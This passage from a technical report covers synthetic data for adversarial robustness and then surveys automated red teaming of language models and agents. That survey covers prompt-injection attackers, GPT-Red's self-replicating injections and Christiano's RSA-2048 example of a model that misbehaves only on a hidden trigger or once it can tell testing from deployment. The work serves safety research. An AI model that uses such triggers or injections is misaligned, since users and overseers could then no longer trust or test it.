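This is the data-processing inequality. $D$ must include any other data the generator learned from and any knowledge its designers built in, for example that a mirrored cat is still a cat.

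Ignoring the limit leads to false confidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and someone builds a generator that produces heads 70% of the time. A million simulated tosses seem to give the coin's bias with a standard error of 0.0005, but the real standard error is still about 0.14 because the generator is based on only ten real tosses. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar limit for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample can determine an unknown quantity such as this bias. It adds that users of synthetic data may need to know how large the original sample was.

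### Why samples can still help

The inequality limits the information in the samples, but classifiers rarely learn everything they could from their training data, as robust overfitting shows. A generator trained on the same photographs has a different task, so it may learn regularities that the classifier misses, such as how cats vary in pose and colour. The classifier can then learn these regularities from the generator's samples.

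Even a crude generator can improve robust accuracy. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each CIFAR-10 class and drew new images from it. These images were extremely blurry, but robust accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points when they made up a fifth of the training mix. It dropped when they made up more than half.

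Extra examples matter more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple two-class problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each class is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, one centred at $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. The coordinates of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, and random noise of size $d^{1/4}$ is added to every coordinate of each point. A single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1%, but that classifier is not robust.

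A rough calculation shows why. Averaging $n$ examples gives a classifier whose weights are the true centre plus noise of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ per coordinate. On ordinary inputs, the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels, and the score is about $d$. An attacker can make it all add up, as in the linear example at the start of this report, and so lower the score by about

$$\epsilon\, d\cdot\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

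This is smaller than $d$ only if $n$ is larger than $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, robust learning therefore needs about ten times as many examples in 10,000 dimensions as in 100, while ordinary learning still needs one.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, because any algorithm needs at least $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, up to a constant. Training a generator on $n$ examples and then a classifier on its samples is a learning algorithm that uses $n$ examples, so the bound applies to it too. Generated data can therefore bring training closer to the best result the real data allow, but cannot improve on that result.

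Generated images have helped raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any new photographs. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network whose robust accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on its training images. They suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly. Five years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported 70.69%, using the same 50,000 photographs and images from a diffusion model trained on them. The network was also much larger and trained for longer, so the generated images account for only part of the difference.

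### Gains from generated images

The most useful generators so far have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Gowal and colleagues added 100 million diffusion images to the CIFAR-10 photographs and raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same network design and a newer diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% by training on generated images alone. Their record model was also trained on real photographs, one for every seven generated images.

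Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping the training time fixed. The table shows robust accuracy for a smaller network, both for the version that did best on validation images and for the version at the end of training:

| Generated images | Best version | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
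| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 or more generated images, robust overfitting disappeared. Adding more images beyond that number brought only small gains, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the size of the network. Their larger network improved from 65.54% with one million images to 70.69% with 50 million, though it also trained for longer with 50 million.

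Gains have been much smaller where real data are plentiful. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, generated images raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% in Gowal and colleagues' tests. They raised it from 28.1% to 28.4% in Sehwag and colleagues' tests, which used smaller images and a weaker attack. These results fit the idea that generated data mainly make up for a shortage of real examples. But ImageNet pictures are also harder to generate, and Gowal and colleagues used only about four generated images per real one, compared with 2,000 on CIFAR-10.

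By December 2025, all the top models on RobustBench's adversarial leaderboards used generated data, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). The top models for resisting ordinary image corruption, such as blur, relied on rule-based changes to real photographs instead.

Samples may not pass on everything useful that a generator has learned. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained classifiers on generated images and also trained their internal activations on attacked images to resemble the diffusion model's. Adding this second objective consistently improved robustness. On CIFAR-10 they used the same diffusion model that had produced the images, so the gain did not come from new photographs.

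### How robustness carries over to real data

A classifier trained on generated images may be less robust on new samples from the generator than on the samples it trained on, and less robust still on real images. Training on more generated samples reduces the first drop but not the second. Sehwag and colleagues proved a limit on how large the second drop can be.

Let $P$ be the real distribution, $Q$ the generator's distribution and $h$ the classifier. The theorem measures robustness by $\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)$, the average distance an attacker must move an input drawn from $P$ to make $h$ misclassify it. This distance is zero for an input that $h$ already misclassifies.

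The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the smallest average distance the grains have to travel to turn one pile into the other. The conditional version moves sand only within a class, then averages over the classes:

$$\mathrm{cwd}(P,Q)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,z)\sim J} d(x,z)\Big].$$

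Here $d(x,z)$ is the distance between two inputs, and $J$ is a way of pairing real inputs $x$ of class $y$ with generated inputs $z$ of the same class. If every class is equally common in $P$ and $Q$, then for any classifier

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,Q)\big|\le \mathrm{cwd}(P,Q).$$

The proof uses the cheapest pairing. Take a real input $x$ and its generated partner $z$, and suppose the nearest error to $z$ is at distance $r$. Going from $x$ to $z$ and on to that error covers a distance of $d(x,z)+r$, so the nearest error to $x$ cannot be farther away than that. Averaging over all pairs gives

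$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)\le \mathrm{Rob}(h,Q)+\mathrm{cwd}(P,Q),$$

and swapping the roles of $x$ and $z$ gives the same inequality with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. The pairing has to stay within a class because an error for a cat may be the correct answer for a dog.

This distance is hard to compute for photographs, so Sehwag and colleagues looked for a substitute. An ordinary network could tell real from generated images at least 98% of the time for all seven generators they tried, so its accuracy was useless for ranking the generators. They then trained networks to tell the two apart while an attacker altered the images. The closer the distributions, the smaller the changes needed to reduce the network to guessing. Their measure, ARC, adds up the network's accuracy above 50% over all sizes of change, so a lower value is better. The table compares ARC with FID, a common measure of image quality for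 which lower is also better. Each robust accuracy is for a network trained only on images from one generator.

| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, whereas FID ranked StyleGAN first and placed DiffBigGAN well ahead of WGAN-ALP. FID is still informative when the generators are similar. Wang and colleagues varied only the number of noise-removal steps in one diffusion model. Increasing the steps from 5 to 20 lowered FID from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy from 57.78% to 63.35%.

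Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much an imperfect generator would raise the loss even with unlimited samples and a network of unlimited size. One of their fitted curves levels off at a loss of 0.56 for images from one of the better generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one. Another gives 0.55 and 0.52, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### When the generator misses a group

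The theorem concerns an average, which can hide a complete failure on a small group. Suppose all inputs belong to one class and are points on a line. Of the real inputs, 90% lie at 0 and 10% at 5, but the generator produces only 0. The classifier is right on inputs below 5 and wrong on inputs at 5 or above.

Every generated input is 5 away from an error, so average robustness on generated data is 5. The generated data lacks a group that makes up 10% of real inputs, and the classifier gets every input in that group wrong, even without an attack. Average robustness on real data is therefore $0.9\times5+0.1\times0=4.5$. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a tenth of the probability mass by 5, so the distance between them is 0.5, which equals the gap in robustness. If the missing group made up only 0.1% of real inputs, the gap would shrink to 0.005, but the classifier would still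 get the whole group wrong.

A small distance between the generated and real distributions does not guarantee similar robust accuracy on them. Suppose all generated inputs lie at 0 on a line, all real ones lie at 0.2, and the classifier starts making errors at 8.1. An attacker who can move an input by up to 8 fails on every generated input and succeeds on every real one.

Mixing in real data helps more with missing groups than the theorem suggests. If a share $p$ of the training distribution is real, the bound is multiplied by $1-p$. With one real image for every seven generated ones, the bound in the first example falls only from 0.5 to about 0.44. But inputs at 5 now make up 1.25% of the training data, so the classifier has a chance to learn them.

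Gowal and colleagues tested how robust accuracy changes with how much of the real distribution the training data covers. To control coverage, they treated one generator's images as the real distribution. In every run, 99% of the training images were blurry Gaussian ones. The remaining 1% came from the "real" distribution and covered from zero to all ten classes. Robust accuracy rose as more classes were covered, and larger networks benefited more. With all ten covered, the largest network was 17 points ahead of the smallest. Large networks apparently need some realistic examples but can make good use of just a few.

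### Attacks within the learned distribution

So far the generator has supplied only the starting images for PGD to attack. An attack can also search for errors among the images the generator can produce. Many generators turn a list of numbers $z$, called a code, into an image $g(z)$. An attack within the learned distribution makes a small change $\zeta$ to the code, rather than to the pixels as an ordinary attack does, and looks for an image $g(z+\zeta)$ that the classifier gets wrong. On pictures of letters, such a change might tilt a letter or thicken its strokes.

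In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) compared attacks that stay within the data distribution with ordinary adversarial attacks. They used image datasets with learned generators, and artificial images whose true distribution they knew. Attacks within the distribution found generalisation errors, meaning that the classifier failed on inputs that could appear in an ordinary test. Training on these inputs improved accuracy on new images. Ordinary adversarial examples left the distribution, because small coordinated changes to thousands of pixels produce patterns that real images don't have.

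A classifier can therefore do well on everything a generator produces and still fail under PGD, so drawing more samples is no substitute for the attack. Gowal and colleagues note that random sampling is unlikely to produce an adversarial image unless the generator was trained to do so, since even strong attacks without access to the classifier's gradients need thousands of queries to find one.

The distinction is less clear when the generator is imperfect. Its images may contain artefacts that real photographs lack, or leave out some real variation. An attack on the generator's codes may therefore find errors on images outside the real distribution and miss some errors on images inside it.

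### Losing rare cases

A generator that misses a rare group does limited harm if developers use its samples once, alongside the real data. The danger grows when they train each new model on samples from the previous one. Li and colleagues describe how this loop narrows the distribution, as rare patterns appear too rarely in the samples and errors reinforce themselves.

Chance alone can produce the first effect. Suppose 1% of a dataset shows a rare condition, and each generator exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Someone draws 100 samples from the first generator, trains the next one on them, and repeats the process. The first round has a $0.99^{100}\approx37\%$ chance of containing no example of the condition. The condition can become more common by luck in some rounds, but once its frequency reaches zero, it stays there. After ten rounds, the condition has disappeared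 in more than 80% of these experiments. Larger samples make this condition less likely to disappear, but even rarer ones remain at risk.

Citing earlier work, Li and colleagues report that the decline is strongest when generated data gradually replace the real data, and that adding real data in every round can reduce it. The image classifiers in this section are at less risk because their generators learned directly from real photographs. Filtering could still remove some rare cases from their training data. For their smaller generated sets, Wang and colleagues kept only the 20% of images in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which may have removed unusual but correct images.

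Judgements can drift, as samples can. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model to judge whether responses met the user's requirements, using its own earlier judgements as training data. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in every round and eventually rejected almost all of them.

### Recombination and computation

One objection to the limit is that generators can produce examples unlike any in their training data. A model trained on red circles, red squares and blue circles may well draw a blue square. The support of the learned distribution can therefore extend beyond the training examples, which is an advantage. But drawing the blue square assumes that colour and shape vary independently. The new example is useful if that assumption is right and misleading if blue squares don't exist or belong to a different class, and the training data cannot show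 which is the case.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise the deeper objection that the data-processing inequality ignores limits on computation, as if every learner could instantly work out everything that follows from its data. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules are short, and in standard information theory its games against itself added almost no information to them, yet it learned a great deal. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. This measure can increase when a program transforms the data.

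This is a good explanation of why generated images help, since real classifiers leave much of the information in their training photographs unused. It does not solve the problem of the missing group. Enough computation can find the winning moves in a game because the rules determine them, but photographs of healthy lungs don't determine what an unphotographed disease looks like, however much computation is used.

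### Outside data and labels

Other ways past the limit add new information, most commonly through pretraining, so they do not contradict the inequality. Wang and colleagues trained one generator only on TinyImageNet, a small dataset drawn from the much larger ImageNet, and took another that had been trained on all of ImageNet. A classifier trained with a million images from the first generator reached 23.40% robust accuracy, and one trained with a million from the second reached 31.30%, though the two runs also mixed real and generated images in different proportions. Gowal and colleagues had reached 26.66% with an older diffusion model trained on ImageNet, so the outside photographs seem to have mattered more than the newer generator.

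Labels for generated images can come from outside the original training data, but often they do not. Gowal and colleagues labelled their generated images with a classifier trained on the same photographs as the generator, so the labels added no information beyond those photographs. The labels did not need to be very accurate. Using a labelling classifier with only 74.47% test accuracy, the large network still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% without generated data.

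A person who labels generated images adds information. If the generator produces an animal halfway between a cat and a dog, the person's label helps locate the boundary between the classes. But the label gives no information about how often such animals occur, or about groups the generator never produces.

### Feedback from a checker

A program that checks outputs can add far more, because it can separate good samples from bad ones without a person. Let $C$ be the checker's results and $Z$ the trained model. Li and colleagues give the new limit as

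$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)+I(X;C\mid D).$$

A checker can make a model's samples more useful for training by selecting the correct ones. Suppose a model writes a million attempts at a proof, ten of which are correct. Training on all of them would mostly reinforce its mistakes. A proof checker can pick out the ten, and training on those makes correct proofs more likely next time. This method needs both the variety that random sampling provides and the checker's selection. The checker must also stay independent of the model, which rules out a judge trained on its own verdicts.

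The data-processing argument limits samples from a learned distribution, so it does not limit systems that search using a check independent of that distribution. Li and colleagues list several such systems that have done well, including AlphaProof, which writes computer-checkable proofs and helped reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Others have found algorithms with better proved guarantees than any known human design. Similar methods have scored well on benchmarks that require proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on how closely the proof resembles the mathematics the model learned from.

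Lean can check mathematical proofs automatically, but image classification has no equivalent tool. A program can check whether an attack changed a classifier's answer, but not whether a generated picture really shows a cat, or whether the generator never produces some kinds of cat.

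## Using generative models to search for failures

In the previous section, generative models supplied ordinary images and PGD produced the attacks. A generative model can also produce attacks itself. Because it generates whole inputs, it isn't limited to small changes to an existing photograph or email. Researchers search for failures in three main ways. They draw many samples and keep those on which the target fails, search the generator's internal codes for a sample that causes a failure, or use reinforcement learning to make the generator produce failures more often.

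### Drawing many samples

Until 2022, chatbot developers relied mostly on people to write test questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write them instead. The model writing the questions and the chatbot being tested were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The team prompted the first model with only the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled 500,000 different questions. A classifier labeled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

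Of the sampled questions, 2.3% were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in an existing collection of questions people wrote to provoke a chatbot. The samples therefore showed how the chatbot could go wrong in fairly innocent conversations, which the human attackers had explored less.

Sampling is limited by the distribution the generator has learned. If a kind of question makes up one in ten million of its samples, a set of 500,000 has about a 5% chance of containing one, even if real users ask it every day. Perez and colleagues advise testers to look at small groups of failures as well as large ones, since a failure that is rare among the samples may be common in use. A tester can also change the prompt to steer the generator towards a topic, but has to think of the topic first.

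The chatbot's replies add information that the generator did not have, so the data-processing argument does not make the search pointless. But they are direct evidence only of how the chatbot behaves on the questions it received, not on questions the generator never writes.

Perez and colleagues also used the replies to guide further sampling. When they put earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those that had provoked offensive replies, the failure rate rose and the questions stayed about as varied. Training the generator on the successful questions raised the failure rate by a similar amount but made the questions less varied.

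### Searching the generator's codes

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched the codes of an image generator for realistic pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Their generator was a GAN that takes a class as well as a code, so they could ask it for a handwritten 3. The search minimised a loss with three parts:

$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{target}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{start}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{class}} .$$

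$L_{\text{target}}$ is low when the target classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, for example 8. $L_{\text{start}}$ penalises codes that move too far from a random starting point, because otherwise the search might return the same picture every time. $L_{\text{class}}$ is low when a second classifier, trained with the generator, still labels the image a 3. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms.

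A picture that isn't made from a labelled photograph has no existing label, so Song and colleagues showed each of their pictures to five people and used the majority answer as the correct label.

One target was a digit classifier with a certificate, a proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 5.8% of the digits. People recognised 88.8% of the pictures made to fool this classifier as the intended digit. For pictures made to fool Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier, the figure was 85.2%. The best published attack that made small changes to real digits had fooled that classifier 10.4% of the time.

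In the test of the certified classifier, people saw only pictures that the classifier had already got wrong. The 11.2% counted as unsuccessful were therefore failures of the generator, because people did not accept them as the intended digit. For instance, people accepted only 57.3% of its 1s. The result shows that realistic errors are easy to find outside the certified set, but it does not measure what share of realistic digits the classifier gets wrong.

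Most of the errors were also specific to the classifier under attack. Song and colleagues took the images of digits that had fooled the adversarially trained network and gave them to a network of the same design without adversarial training, which classified 95.1% of them correctly.

The search can only find images that the generator can produce. It also becomes less effective if the generator stays fixed while the classifier learns. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, but did not stop an attack that retrained the generator against the classifier.

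### Training the attacker on its successes

Language models usually generate text one word fragment at a time and have no single latent code to search. Researchers instead train the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the target fails. Perez and colleagues raised the rate of offensive replies to over 40% this way, but 78% of the generated questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had learned to produce variations of the question of what someone would do if they were invisible.

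This collapse happens because the attacker is rewarded only for success. Suppose it knows three strategies, which work 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. Using all three equally often gives an average success rate of 50%, while always using the first gives 60%. The reward therefore favours the first strategy, and a defender trained on the resulting attacks gets no practice against the other two.

Perez and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing the attacker for moving too far from its original distribution. A stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and difficult as those in the human collection, but these questions succeeded less often than those produced with a weaker penalty.

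Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety while an attacker and a defender trained together. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and another model turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates, the share of variety retained is

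$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)} .$$

After 24 updates, this share was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over those updates, the success rate of first attempts against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety first increased, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, so a short experiment could have given the opposite impression.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that repeatedly updating the defender delayed the loss of variety in the attacker's attacks, but by the 24th iteration the attacks were about as varied in runs with the updates as in runs without them.

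Training does not always reduce the variety of an attacker's output this much. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the best of the trained attackers produced attacks only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and the more successful trained attackers tended to produce more varied attacks.

### Rewarding variety

Many methods now reward variety directly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) builds on the work of Perez and colleagues by encouraging the attacker to explore. Rainbow Teaming, from the same year, keeps an archive of different kinds of attacks and searches for good examples of each. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a direct reward for variety made attacks more varied and more successful in some runs, but made the attacker perform very poorly in others.

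Another approach changes the objective so that the attacker uses each attack in proportion to its reward. In the example with three strategies, it would use them 40%, 33% and 27% of the time. The average success rate would be about 51% instead of 60%, but the defender would see all three. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) tries to make this approach more reliable, and *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) applies it to attacks in English and Turkish. With either this objective or a reward for variety, an attacker still can't learn to use a strategy that it never tries.

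A developer who wants to train on the attacks needs to know whether their variety makes the defender more robust. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with two earlier attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% of the 560 training tasks and PISmith on 69%. PISmith also produced more successful injections, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

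The team then trained defenders on each collection and attacked them with three methods that had not been used in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever method did best:

| Defender and how it was trained | On RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good responses | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
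| Llama-3.1-8B, copying good responses | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The more successful attacker produced the less robust defender in three of the four comparisons. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and only the first row shows a large difference. The results are good evidence that a higher attack success rate does not guarantee better training data, but weak evidence that it makes the data worse. Copying good responses made Llama more resistant, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to about 16%, and a model that does less has fewer opportunities to obey an attacker.

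He and colleagues suspected that both programs had been rewording a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, and combined similar descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. Another model then rated how well the dictionary explained a separate collection of injections, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen, the score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of its nine updates.

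PIPETTE, their own attacker, gets an extra reward for a successful injection that the current dictionary explains badly:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\text{explained}) .$$

The extra reward is 0.1 if the dictionary explains 90% of a successful injection, and 0.8 if it explains 20%. Failed attacks get no reward, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense. The program also keeps old strategies when it rebuilds the dictionary, so the attacker cannot get the reward again by returning to one. PIPETTE's dictionary explained about 60% of the separate collection on Qwen and 77% on Llama.

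This is among the more direct measurements of an attacker's coverage, but it uses only one outside collection of attacks, and a language model produced the ratings. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against defenders trained with the whole system, and these defenders completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. The system also includes a new way of training the defender, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks.

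Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, store explanations of weaknesses instead of successful attacks. One AI agent proposes why a target might fail and what evidence would refute this, and only then does another design an attack to test it. The system keeps an explanation if at least three tests confirm it and

$$\frac{\text{confirmations}+1}{\text{conclusive tests}+2}\ge 0.6 .$$

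Three confirmations in four tests are enough, since 4/6 is about 0.67, but three in five are not. The system found 117 weaknesses in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and Mao and colleagues grouped these weaknesses into eight families.

With one attempt per new task and no further search, attacks built from these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for attacks built from what the best competing program had stored. The benchmarks' own published attacks averaged about 37%, higher than all five competing programs, and did slightly better than the new system on one of the three benchmarks. An automated search can therefore miss attacks that someone has already published.

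Mao and colleagues also removed the component that reviews the explanations every ten rounds. The success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points. As in PIPETTE, success during the search poorly predicted how useful the results would be later. Other systems, such as Claudini (March 2026), automatically discover attack algorithms rather than individual attacks.

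### The Atlas loop and its successor

The attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 is part of a complete cycle of finding and repairing failures in its Atlas browsing agent:

1. The attacker tests drafts of an injection in its simulator.
2. It submits a final attack. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker according to whether the attack worked.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt.
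4. OpenAI releases the new agent, and the search starts again against that version. If outsiders are using a new technique, OpenAI can add it to the cycle.

Some of the attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human red-teaming had not. One of these, a new class of attacks, led OpenAI to release an update to all Atlas users. But OpenAI's post gives no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update, so it contains no measured reduction in risk. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

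In July 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a much larger version of this approach. It trained an attacker against many defenders at once, using about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. It also trained the defenders, rewarding them for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so refusing to do anything earned no reward. Training against a varied group of defenders should keep the attacker from relying on the quirks of one model.

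Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also succeeded in more scenarios than human red-teamers in a test based on the public competition by Dziemian and colleagues. The test's goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI had used precursors of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6, which it called its most robust model so far against prompt injection.

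OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to evaluate its models, which raises the problem of using the same attacker for training and testing. Wallace and colleagues say they also measure robustness outside the training distribution. Outsiders cannot easily check the attacker because OpenAI keeps it in-house, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*.

The attacker can surprise its developers within the settings they give it. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. This happened only in simulation, and OpenAI planned to train future models against such injections.

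The developers still choose the settings, adapting tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models' capabilities. In each task, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a small set of files. From the defender's reactions, the attacker can learn a great deal about how the defender behaves in these tasks, but it cannot learn about a kind of software that appears in none of them or an attack that needs two separate websites to work together.

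### Christiano's argument

Even a varied and well-trained attacker may leave dangerous failures behind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a general argument for this in 2018. It has four premises:

1. A powerful AI system could cause irreversible damage in a single failure, so good average performance is not enough.
2. Adversarial training corrects the failures that the adversary finds.
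3. However long the adversary searches, it will probably miss some.
4. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it can present the system with situations that trigger the missed failures.

A system could therefore pass every attack in training and still fail catastrophically in use. Christiano illustrates the third premise by supposing that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year is about $2^{25}$ seconds, so a year's search would reach roughly the 25th failure. A search with a thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more.

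The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because training on the failures an adversary finds can also correct some it misses, as the experiments with held-out attacks showed. But the argument fails completely only if training corrects every catastrophic failure the system might have, and none of those experiments came close to showing that.

The first premise covers fewer failures than it may seem to. Christiano distinguishes failures in which a new situation confuses the system and it performs badly from failures in which the system stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thinks ruling out the first kind in every case is neither necessary nor possible. He worries more about the second kind but considers it less likely and possibly avoidable.

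### The RSA-2048 example

In Christiano's best-known example, an adversary could understand a failure completely and still be unable to trigger it. The example relies on multiplying two prime numbers being much easier than recovering them from their product. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error. Nobody has published the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge.

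A model might behave well unless its input contains those factors. To trigger the bad behaviour, an adversary would have to write an input that contains them, which means solving the challenge. If the model stays in use long enough, somebody may solve the challenge and publish the factors, and the model will misbehave once they appear in its input.

The methods for estimating rare failures do not help much here, because the right factors have an astronomically small probability under a test distribution that a developer can construct today. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on that distribution would be practically zero, and it would be wrong for future inputs.

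Random failures are easier to deal with. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger considers a model that misbehaves with the same unknown probability at every step, in training and in use. Suppose it has behaved well $n$ times, and that every value of this probability seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is then

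$$\frac{m}{n+m+1} .$$

After a million clean tests, the formula gives about a 50% chance of at least one failure in a million uses and a 99.9% chance in a billion. More tests lower this chance, but not for the RSA-2048 model. The formula doesn't apply if a model can distinguish training from use, because its behaviour in training then doesn't predict its behaviour in use.

The example stands for any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce, and nobody expects a model to watch for this number itself. A specific date is a poor example of such a condition because a tester can write it into a prompt. A detailed, consistent record of events that have not happened yet is a better one because it would be much harder to fake.

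### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano suggested making the adversary's job easier, and Hubinger developed the idea as relaxed adversarial training. The adversary only has to describe an input that would make the model misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than write one. An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if the estimated behaviour is bad.

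For a description $\alpha$, the penalty depends on how likely such an input is in use and how likely the model is to misbehave if it gets one:

$$P(\text{bad})\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha).$$

If there is a 1% chance that the model will ever see the factors, and it would certainly misbehave if it did, the estimate is 1%. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the probability that both things happen, so the estimate cannot exceed the true risk if the probabilities are accurate. It equals the true risk if the description covers every input that causes bad behaviour.

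Having the adversary describe an input instead of producing one moves the difficulty to the overseer. An adversary could offer the description "an input on which the model misbehaves", which is always relevant but leaves all the work to the overseer. The overseer has to estimate how the model would respond to an input that nobody can show it, which requires understanding how the model works internally.

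Hubinger's overseer is a stronger version of the model, perhaps helped by people, so it may be untrustworthy if the model is. One possible answer is to check the model often enough that it can never become deceptive between two checks, and to have an earlier version that passed do the checking. Hubinger considers the most critical requirement to be that some model both performs well and is transparent enough for the overseer to be confident that it is safe. If no such model can be found, Hubinger concludes, the approach has little chance of working. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has shown that an overseer can reliably estimate whether a large model is safe.

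### Changing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to relax the adversary's task. A network processes an input in stages. If $f$ is the first part of the network and $g$ the rest, the adversary adds a change $\delta$ to the activations between them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

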